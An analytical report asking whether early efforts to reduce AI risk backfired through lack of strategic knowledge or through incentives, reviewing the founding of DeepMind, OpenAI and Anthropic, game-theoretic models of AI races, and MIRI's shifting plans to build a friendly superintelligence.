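# Were early AI-risk backfires failures of strategic knowledge or of incentives?

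## The question and how cases can help to answer it

Since about 2000, a small circle of researchers, donors and entrepreneurs has tried to reduce the danger advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could pose to humanity. They worry that a machine more capable than people could escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. Some of their efforts helped create or strengthen the three companies that now lead the field: DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models.

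Each of the three companies drew on people who feared AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who warned early of the danger, introduced DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm then invested about $2.25 million, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI a few months after telling Google's Larry Page, during a quarrel, that the machines would destroy humanity. When Anthropic raised $124 million in its first year, the lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety work (Anthropic, 2021). The three companies now compete for money, staff and customers. Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it.

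A backfire is an action that was meant to reduce the risk from AI but plausibly increased it. One explanation of the early backfires is that the people involved did not understand how founding or funding a laboratory would change everyone else's behaviour, and that more research on such questions before 2015 would have prevented the backfires. The rival explanation is that ambition, money and competition would have overridden any analysis. How much such research is worth today depends partly on which explanation is closer to the truth.

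### Organisations and dates

Most of the dates below appear in *Timeline of AI safety* or in the organisations' own histories.

- 2000: Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003, according to MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its name since 2013), Yudkowsky had realised that such a machine might not share human values, and the organisation turned to that problem. It now calls for a halt to AI development.
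- 2005: The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University group that studied big-picture questions such as the risk of human extinction. It closed in April 2024.
- 2010: Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
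- 2014: Google bought DeepMind. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that set out the case for AI risk. In May the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened, a non-profit that brings AI developers together with outside experts and campaigns on dangerous technologies. Its conference in Puerto Rico the following January, which Future of Life Institute's *Our history* describes, gathered leading AI builders to discuss the benefits and pitfalls of their work.
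- 2015: Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety. This grantmaker, which mainly directs the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, grew out of a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in 2017, as GiveWell (2017) explains. It has gone by the name Coefficient Giving since November 2025. In December 2015 Musk, the start-up investor Sam Altman and several researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit. The launch statement, which Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted, described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
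- 2017: Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million.
- 2019: OpenAI, by now with a for-profit company under the non-profit, took $1 billion from Microsoft.
- 2020–2021: OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model (a system that learns from enormous amounts of text and can then write its own). Dario Amodei, who had led that work, left with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic.
- 2022: In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic hurried out rival products.
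- 2023: In March FLI published an open letter that called for a pause on training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May executives of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as reported by Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.
- 2026: In September people inside the laboratories were asking for somebody to slow the race, as the title of Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) has it. By October Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Associated Press' *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) they wanted more capital for the same race. Anthropic's shares were trading before the end of November.

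### Strategic knowledge and incentives

Strategic knowledge means knowing how actions such as founding, funding or publicising change what others do and the overall risk. It differs from knowing how to build AI and from knowing how to align it, that is, how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Someone can know a great deal about alignment and still misjudge how rivals will respond to a new laboratory.

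Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, illustrates the difference. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who helped invent it, meant it as an alignment method. It also raised capabilities (what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe) by turning language models from machines that continue a text into assistants that people would pay for. For this reason, henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, counts RLHF as essential to building what its inventors feared. Whether the method would work was a technical question, but what companies would do with it once it worked was a strategic one, which expertise in machine learning does not settle.

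FHI called the broad version of this inquiry macrostrategy, the study of how present actions bear on humanity's long-term future. Its researchers looked for "crucial considerations", facts that would overturn a plan, such as a walker's discovery that the map is upside down. The thinking is older than the label, which came into use only in the institute's later years (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). But few people did this work as a job. In its early years FHI employed three researchers besides its director, and they spent part of their time on less relevant topics to bring in funding. Its AI governance programme began in 2017, two years after OpenAI was founded.

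Incentives are what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose from a choice: money, power, status, a job, or a lead over a rival. In AI, their effect is fairly predictable. Coefficient Giving (2025) notes that the rewards for advancing capabilities come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. The usual result is racing, which means developing AI faster, or with less care, because others are developing it too. The financial incentives have become very large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each in November 2026. Money is not the only incentive, however. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, but To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reported in 2026 that struggles over power and credit also played a part.

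Knowledge and incentives are not separate causes, because motivated reasoning leads people to adopt beliefs that suit their interests, often without noticing. Someone who would get to run a laboratory, for example, has a reason to find the argument for starting one persuasive. Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders wholeheartedly believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world. It is hard to tell from outside whether that judgement was sound or merely flattering to them.

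### Three ways knowledge can fail

"They did not know" can mean several things, with different remedies.

- Missing knowledge: nobody had worked the matter out.
- Unheard knowledge: somebody had worked it out, but the decider never came across it.
- Rejected knowledge: the decider heard the argument and did not accept it.

The Singularity Institute in 2000 looks like a case of missing knowledge. Its founders set out to hasten smarter-than-human AI, then changed course after Yudkowsky thought the problem through. They lacked knowledge about alignment more than about strategy, but the pattern is the same. Even this case is not clear-cut, because some of what the founders lacked was already in print. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had written in 1960 about the danger of machines whose purposes differ from ours.

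Musk's case is easier to classify. Over lunch in about 2012, he explained to Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he had not thought of that danger. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been publishing on it for about ten years, so more papers would not have helped Musk as this conversation did. But his next step suggests that knowing about the danger was not enough, because he bought a stake in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Learning that AI might be dangerous is different from learning how his investment would affect the danger.

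Suleyman had certainly heard the argument. When asked about building a technology he considered risky, he said he saw no contradiction, since the goal was to mitigate the downsides and not to stop or pause development. People who reject an argument this way may be reasoning in their own interest, or they may just disagree, and sometimes they turn out to be right.

More research is enough on its own only when the knowledge is missing. If the knowledge exists but the decider hasn't heard it, someone the decider trusts has to deliver it. If the decider has rejected the knowledge, stronger evidence may persuade an honest sceptic, but a decider with a great deal at stake may have to be constrained by a law, a contract or a board with the power to refuse.

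### Two tests

The choice test is whether the same person, with the same interests but better analysis, would have chosen differently. Holding the interests fixed matters because it is easy to imagine a wiser founder who is also less ambitious, which changes two things at once. Evidence for the test comes from what decision-makers wrote at the time, the objections they heard and answered, and how they behaved later, once they knew more.

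If the answer is yes, we then apply the replacement test, which is whether someone else would have taken the step anyway. People who take a risky step often claim that someone else would have, and this claim is called the replacement argument. Sometimes it is plainly correct. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

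But the existence of a ready substitute in 2026, when several rich companies are at the frontier, is little evidence that there was one in 2015 or 2018. henryaj compares the scaling of language models with the actions of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard first urged colleagues to keep the idea quiet, and pressed for an American bomb only after concluding that Germany was working on one. With language models, henryaj argues, it is not obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training them, but henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would otherwise have happened. A substitute might also arrive three years later, or with less money, and if a delay leaves more time for safety work, then the original step still did some harm.

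Together the tests bear on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decider learns something first. For strategic research meant to prevent a backfire, a rough version is:

value of research ≈ P(found) × P(heard) × P(accepted and acted on) × share not replaced × harm

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, and the "share not replaced" is the part of the harm that nobody else would have caused. If, for illustration, each of the first four terms were one half, the research would remove a sixteenth of the expected harm. Funding more research directly raises only the first term, and if any of the other three is close to zero, the product stays close to zero, however good the work is. But preventing a sixteenth of a very large harm may still be worth far more than the salaries of a few researchers.

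### The cases

The six episodes used in the tests differ in how much the decision-makers knew and how much they stood to gain, roughly as follows.

| Episode | What the deciders knew | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The Singularity Institute and the funding of DeepMind, 2000–2014 | Little in 2000; by 2010 the basic danger, with less thought given to rivalry between companies | Little money for the Institute; shares for the investors |
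| The founding of OpenAI, 2015 | A fair amount: *Superintelligence* had come out the year before | Influence over the technology and a rival to Google |
| OpenAI's commercial turn, 2017–2019 | Much: the laboratory had its own safety researchers | The money to stay in the race |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Much: AI safety had been a focus area since 2016 | No profit; some influence over OpenAI |
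| Language models and Anthropic, 2018–2023 | Much: the founders had published research on AI safety | A company of their own, and later billions in investment |
| Calls by laboratory leaders to slow down, 2023–2026 | Most of all: they ran the companies | A great deal to lose by slowing down alone |

If ignorance was the main cause, mistakes should become rarer further down the table, as the deciders come to know more, but if incentives were, mistakes should persist or get worse. *Ethical AI*, a teaching piece from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, takes the second view, that competition overwhelmed the founders' moral judgements. Knowledge and money grew over the same years, so simply comparing early cases with late ones cannot separate their effects. Open Philanthropy's grant helps because the decider was well informed and had no prospect of profit, so if the grant was a mistake,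 greed is a poor explanation for it. The calls to slow down show what some of the same people do when they say openly that racing is dangerous and still have companies to run.

The net effect of all these episodes is still disputed. They are also not a random sample of attempts to make AI safer, because they became well known for seeming to have gone badly.

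## What had been written about AI races before OpenAI was founded

When Musk, Altman and their colleagues launched OpenAI in December 2015, a reader could have finished nearly everything in print about AI races in a few weeks. There were a handful of papers, some blog series and part of a bestselling book, and most of it was free online. The writers warned clearly that competition would push developers to cut corners on safety, but they wrote much less about what happens when someone who fears AI responds by starting or funding a company.

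### From a danger to a race

The earliest work was mostly about the danger of AI itself. Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006, and it was published in 2008 as a long chapter in a book on global catastrophes. The chapter opens with the complaint that people decide too early that they understand AI. Its section on strategy sorts plans by whether they need the cooperation of everybody, a majority, or only one determined group. It includes a brief argument about races, which is that a plan that needs everybody fails as soon as one group defects.

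Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made competition the main subject of *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Some writers at the time wanted regulation to slow AI down. Others replied that it would fail because jurisdictions compete, and sometimes cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked where the nuclear comparison fails, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) examined the differences in more detail.

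A small lead could matter more in an AI race than it did in the nuclear one. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not turn its four-year head start into a lasting monopoly. But an AI that speeds up research, including research on AI, might turn a lead of a few months into a gap of many technological generations, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely. An AI project could also cause a catastrophe while its developers are still working on it, whereas a bomb is dangerous mainly when someone uses it. Whoever finished first would get most of the benefit while everybody shared the risk, so each developer has a reason to take more risk than is good for the group. Shulman and Armstrong also expected cheating on any treaty to be easy, because AI research, they wrote, needs only skilled researchers and computing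 hardware, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised equipment.

They added that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would be more likely to take the lead. If so, a convincing paper does little good unless it convinces the least worried developer, because the developers it does convince slow down and fall behind. But this doesn't cover founders who enter the race because they are worried, and all three of today's leading companies had founders or early backers like that.

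Almost all of this writing was about states. A reader commenting under the online abstract asked whether a race between corporations also deserved consideration, and mentioned IBM. It was a good question, because entrepreneurs made the decisions of 2010 and 2015. A company can run out of money or be sold, and its best staff can leave to found a rival.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, published a list of unanswered strategic questions in the series *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), which also covered humanity's efforts so far and the history of the early arguments. He asked how to reduce the risk of an arms race, how to attract more funding for work on extinction risks, and how to ensure that a team building a safe AI keeps its altruistic intentions. So by 2012 people in the field had noticed that good intentions might not last, but they did not know how to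 preserve them.

### A race in numbers

Shulman and Armstrong had promised a game-theoretic model of a risky race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, delivered one in eight pages. It rests on these assumptions:

- Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
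- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success no better than a disaster.

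The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole difference between the weakest and the strongest possible team, and if µ is 5, it gains only a fifth of that difference. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

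The case is easiest to follow when every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2, and the follower can win by setting its own safety just below 0.3. The follower would then have slightly less than a 30% chance of success and would otherwise cause a disaster. At full enmity, the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it takes that risk. The leader can foresee this, so it cuts its own safety to 0.3, where the follower could draw level only by dropping every precaution and making a disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

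The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write s for the leader's safety level, Δ for its lead in capability and e for the enmity. To draw level, the follower has to go down to a safety level of s − Δ, so winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower. Standing aside is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stands aside as long as e × s is no larger than Δ, and the highest safety level the leader can afford is

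leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, with a maximum of 1.

If enmity between the same two teams were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%.

The average risk depends on the average lead. If µ is 1, the capabilities of n teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, which have the same average length. The lead is one of these gaps, so its expected length is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity the leader's safety equals its lead. With two teams, average safety is therefore one third and the chance of disaster is 67%. The chance rises to 75% with three teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues' formula, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e, gives the same figures at the boundary where µ and e both equal 1.

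The 67% figure depends entirely on the chosen values of µ and enmity, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Comparing one setting with another is more useful. For someone deciding in 2015 whether to found a third laboratory, the new team adds eight percentage points to the risk if enmity stays at 1. But a well-meaning founder usually hopes that the new team will make the whole field more cooperative. In the model, enmity between all three teams has to fall from 1 to about 0.75 to bring the risk back to 67%, the figure for two hostile teams. If it falls to 0.5, the risk is 53%.

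*Racing to the Precipice* does not include this calculation, because it takes the number of teams as given. Anyone with the paper and a spreadsheet could have done it in an afternoon. It is harder to estimate how a new laboratory would affect relations between the existing ones, and the model does not help with that. The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity and the same attitude to disaster, so it cannot represent a founder who is more careful than the rest. Such a founder would still face the follower's problem, because a team that insists on more safety than its lead allows will lose.

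The three authors advised groups to merge, or at least to build trust and share technologies. They also suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. A reader who accepted the model would have needed a good reason to found an independent competitor, since that is close to the opposite of a merger.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two other conditions. If no team knows any capability, not even its own, all of them choose the same safety level, µ/(en). They have to, because a team that does not know its own strength cannot adjust its precautions to it. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. With two teams at full enmity, for example, each sets its safety at half its capability. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

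| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. The paper describes real developers in 2013 as close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route led there. If that is right, progress would move the field out of the safest of the three conditions.

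The effect of learning about rivals, on top of knowing one's own strength, is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, danger rises the more teams know about each other, but in the table this happens only in the third row, where the risk goes from 33% to 42%. In the first two rows, knowledge of rivals changes nothing, and at enmity 0.5 it makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception themselves. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. If skill matters a great deal, the top two teams are much more likely to be close than all the teams are to be weak, so secrecy is safer.

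The 2013 model also excludes luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised it to a race between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. At very high decisiveness their results match those of 2013, and at lower values public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In the example they plot, the order changes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 in the score gives about a 65% chance of winning. Public knowledge reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart, but leads states that discover they are close to cut their precautions. The harm outweighs the benefit only when small leads nearly settle the race. Complete ignorance is still never more dangerous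 than private knowledge. Shulman and Armstrong had already listed random variation in development times, the factor that changed the result, in 2011.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate each combination of secrecy and distance with a historical case. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the Americans built faster. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States sped up its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These are single examples picked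 to fit the model, so they show little more than that its mechanisms can occur.

None of this shows that strategic research is dangerous, because strategic knowledge is different from information about rivals. Information about rivals covers facts such as how far along a competitor is or how many chips it has. Albert Einstein lacked this kind of information, and later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Strategic knowledge is about how people will respond to such facts. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* already have complete strategic knowledge, since they know the rules, the payoffs and the best reply to every choice, but they still reach a 67% chance of disaster.

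Knowing that they are in a destructive race does not help the racers, because each still does best by cutting corners. The model could help people who can change its inputs: a founder deciding whether to add a team, a donor deciding whether to fund one, or a government that can impose a minimum level of safety on all of them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports consistent experimental evidence. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The study concludes that safety failures may come from competition itself as well as from people underestimating the risk. Running a company is very different from taking part in a laboratory experiment, but there is no obvious reason why having billions of dollars at stake would make people less sensitive to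 falling behind.

### Investors and the common good

The literature also contained an early version of the replacement argument. In MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), economist James Miller imagines a company trying to build AGI. It could fail, make its investors very rich, or cause an upheaval that makes money worthless, possibly because everyone is dead. A selfish investor can ignore the upheaval, since no other investment would have paid off then either. Suppose a founder cannot raise money for a project that will probably just fail. Miller concludes that the shares would become more attractive if the founder switched to a plan with the same chance of success but in which failure destroys humanity, because the investor would no longer risk missing out on better returns elsewhere.

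Muehlhauser, the interviewer, objected that investors could refuse to fund such a company. Miller answered with a story about a mine containing a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. The mine's promoter tells each investor that others will pay, so the mine will open without their money, and that if this company doesn't dig, another will. Each investor faces the danger either way and may as well share the profit. A selfish investor weighs how much their own money changes the chance of catastrophe, which for most investors is close to zero.

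The economist Robin Hanson thought Miller's assumptions were extreme. He expected a whole AI industry, with many firms each making a small part of the product, instead of one company that remakes the world overnight. Miller conceded that his analysis would be worthless if a sudden upheaval were unlikely enough. That concession applies to the argument about worthless money. The argument about replacement depends only on there being other willing investors, and an industry like the one Hanson described would have plenty. The replacement argument is weakest when few people want to invest, as in 2010, when hardly anyone was offering to fund AGI and a single cheque could make a real difference.

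Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much larger audience in 2014. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom recommends that collaboration begin early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it. This fits the race model, in which ignorance keeps everyone careful. But he also saw that early on, few people think the project important enough to negotiate about. As a first step, he proposed the "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who later worked at OpenAI, replied in the same discussion that many of the proposals depend on AI being easy to improve once it reaches a certain level.

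For this report's question, a bigger problem with the common good principle is that almost anyone could adopt it. Someone who wanted to merge the existing projects could appeal to it, and so could someone who wanted to start a new one because the existing projects seemed selfish. The principle only states a goal, and the race model shows how teams with tolerable goals can take terrible risks. Even if OpenAI's founders had read the principle, they could not have concluded from it alone that they should stay out.

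Other writers had begun to think about private developers as well. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay that draws on both Shulman's paper and the race model, considers developers who hide from governments or move to a country that will shelter them. The possibility that governments would watch companies race openly without intervening got less attention.

### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

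Few organisations could have extended this work, and one of them, MIRI, was cutting back. In April 2013 it announced that strategic research would take only a minority of its research budget for the year (MIRI 2013). Most of its effort would go to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI that keeps humane values. MIRI still wrote that more strategic research would have high value if the quality was high, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it.

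MIRI gave several reasons for choosing mathematics over strategic research. Good strategic research was hard to buy because very few people had the knowledge and ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up when most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. MIRI also thought it had an advantage over other groups in Friendly AI. Finally, academics engaged more readily with mathematics. Strategic work crosses disciplines, involves speculation and rests on assumptions that many researchers do not share, whereas Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on one of MIRI's mathematical drafts within hours. This last reason is partly about incentives, since a small institute that wanted respect and recruits had a motive to work on problems that professors would recognise.

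MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) shows that it still produced papers, including *Racing to the Precipice*, as well as book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. It also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*. The most popular item, a post about when AI would arrive, drew about 15,500 unique page views. None of the most-viewed pages was about races, but the figures exclude PDF downloads and so would have missed most readers of *Racing to the Precipice*.

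Muehlhauser concluded in the review that researchers had already done the easiest work, and that it might take ten doctoral theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on a strategically important variable. Such an update doubles the odds of a claim, for instance moving someone from 50% to 67% confidence. He was thinking of variables such as when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve, and forecasting these does take a lot of effort. But the race model took only eight pages, and it should considerably change a reader's view of whether an extra competitor makes things safer. Questions about incentives were probably much easier to study than questions about dates, and MIRI did not separate the two in its reasoning.

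That October, Muehlhauser gave further reasons in a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that some strategic insights would come only from trying to solve the technical problems, and that technical work attracted stronger thinkers, who could then turn to strategy too. To encourage this, he was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*. Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei asked the questions. Amodei asked whether a vision system that Google might build in ten or twenty years could be a safe component of a larger AI. So three years before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was under discussion, people who would matter a great deal to these events were already talking to some of the few who had studied AI strategy.

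In June 2014 the institute planned to reduce its strategic work further. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), it would finish a few pending projects and then leave most of this work to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers". CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. Two of these three organisations did not yet have researchers for the job, and FHI's programme on AI governance was still three years away, so the division of labour made more sense in principle than in practice. OpenAI's founders made their decision during those three years.

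In its review, MIRI also mentions a large backlog of strategic research that it and its collaborators at FHI had completed but not explained clearly anywhere. Insiders already knew this material, but someone needed to write it up for others. Paying for more original research would not have spread it.

### What nobody had worked out

A reader in 2015 could have learned why a race is dangerous once it is under way. The main gaps in the literature were how races start and how they affect the organisations in them.

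*Racing to the Precipice* fixes the number of teams in advance, so it cannot explain why a new one appears or how the others respond to its arrival. Economists had been modelling market entry for decades, and a version of the race in which each founder decides whether to join could easily have been built in 2014. Contracts that would make losing less painful could also have been studied then. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) took the public-information version of the model and added a clause under which developers promise to share extremely large profits. It needed no methods that were unavailable eight years earlier. By 2021 the number of teams had grown. A 2020 survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

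The cost of computing power was harder to foresee. Shulman and Armstrong treated computers as something any serious project would have, which was reasonable in 2011. The leading systems later needed so many specialised chips that only very rich companies, or laboratories with very rich backers, could train them. This undermined the idea of a non-profit at the frontier and made large projects easier to spot than Shulman and Armstrong had expected. A confident prediction would have been difficult before 2015. MIRI had interviewed a chip expert about the limits of hardware progress and reported that the interview changed its views only slightly. Even without a prediction, a founder could have prepared well enough by asking what a non-profit would do if the price of staying competitive rose a hundredfold, and writing down the answer before hiring anyone.

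Research could most easily have filled the gap about how funders respond to warnings. Miller had described purely selfish investors, but nobody had published a comparable account of frightened ones, although Musk had already reacted to a warning about AI by buying shares in an AI company, and physicists who feared a German bomb had helped to produce an American one. MIRI had published a short history of ethically concerned scientists in 2013. It had also found that an expert interview took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis. Yet of its sixteen interviews that year, only Miller's has a title about the incentives of AI companies. A dozen interviews with technology investors would not have predicted what any one billionaire would do, but they would probably have shown that investors can easily believe AI is dangerous and still want to own some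 of it.

The AI literature had no answer to Muehlhauser's question about keeping a team altruistic, but much of the evidence was in other fields. In the 1990s, several American non-profit health insurers had become for-profit companies under scrutiny from regulators and lawyers. Someone who studied those cases could have told a founder in 2015 which promises a court would enforce and which would last only if the people who made them stayed in their jobs. No research could have predicted how a particular board would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

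## The Singularity Institute and the funding of DeepMind, 2000–2014

The Singularity Institute had no shareholders and was funded by donations, so its mistakes are harder to blame on money than those of the companies that came later. For more than a decade it planned to build a superintelligence itself. It never built one, but in 2010 it helped DeepMind find its first major investor.

### The plan to build a safe superintelligence

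In 2000 the Singularity Institute's founders told the US tax authorities that their mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later gave up that assumption but kept the plan. He thought a friendly machine would exist only if somebody built one, and in a 2011 video he said, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

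The official aim changed several times over the years:

| Year | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a Friendly AI that improves itself |
| 2007 | Develop safe and stable AGI that can modify itself |
| 2010 | Develop the theory of such an AI, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |
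| 2017 | See that somebody builds a "minimal aligned AGI", just capable enough to end the period of acute danger |
| 2023 | Persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI |

The words "as necessary" were a compromise between Muehlhauser, who hoped that MIRI would never have to build anything, and Yudkowsky, who was more willing to. In the 2013 conversation with Karnofsky and others, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it", though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement".

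At first he had in mind a "sovereign", an AI powerful enough to secure the future that would act on its own understanding of what humanity wants. Around 2015 MIRI's thinking moved towards a "task AGI", a more limited system that would do one large job, such as preventing anyone else from launching a dangerous AI. By the end of 2020 its senior staff had concluded that their main line of recent research had largely failed.

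### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, had been arguing against the plan since 2004. That year he suggested that the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to raise human intelligence. He later suggested that cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people of exceptional ability, and that the world could try to delay serious AI work until they were old enough to help.

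In December 2025 Dai reopened the argument. He expected a defender to say that nobody around 2013 could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth a try. He replied that there were good reasons to reject it even without that knowledge:

- A small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, would have to settle what a good future is for everyone. If the philosopher made a mistake, nobody else on the team could catch it.
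- Some safety problems are "illegible", meaning that the people working on a system may not notice that they exist.
- Success would leave a few people in a position to seize enormous power.
- Everybody else would bear a risk that they had never agreed to.
- The attempt could encourage others to race.

He supported the point about hidden problems with a comparison to cryptography. Experts around the world have checked published security proofs for codes and protocols, and years later someone has found that a proof rested on a false assumption. They missed these errors even though cryptography is a simpler field with decades of open review. MIRI's plan depended on speed and secrecy, which rule out that kind of review.

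None of these objections requires knowledge of neural networks, so someone could have made all of them in 2004. The failure therefore looks more like rejecting available knowledge than lacking it. However, Dai was a party to the old dispute, and his 2025 arguments are more complete than his 2004 suggestion. He says that the term "illegible safety problems" is new, although the idea of traps that a small team might miss is not.

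According to Dai, overconfidence kept the Institute from accepting the objections. Yudkowsky had claimed to have solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean, and said he was willing to try to solve every relevant philosophical problem by himself. A participant who defended the plan agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident, but doubted that he would have launched a machine based on a false solution.

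The same defender thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Dai rejected even this, because people tend to think themselves careful and others reckless. Almost any founder can therefore believe that they meet the condition, and the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all believed something like it. Even an organisation with no profits can offer its members the chance to be the people who save the world, which is a powerful incentive that more analysis may not weaken.

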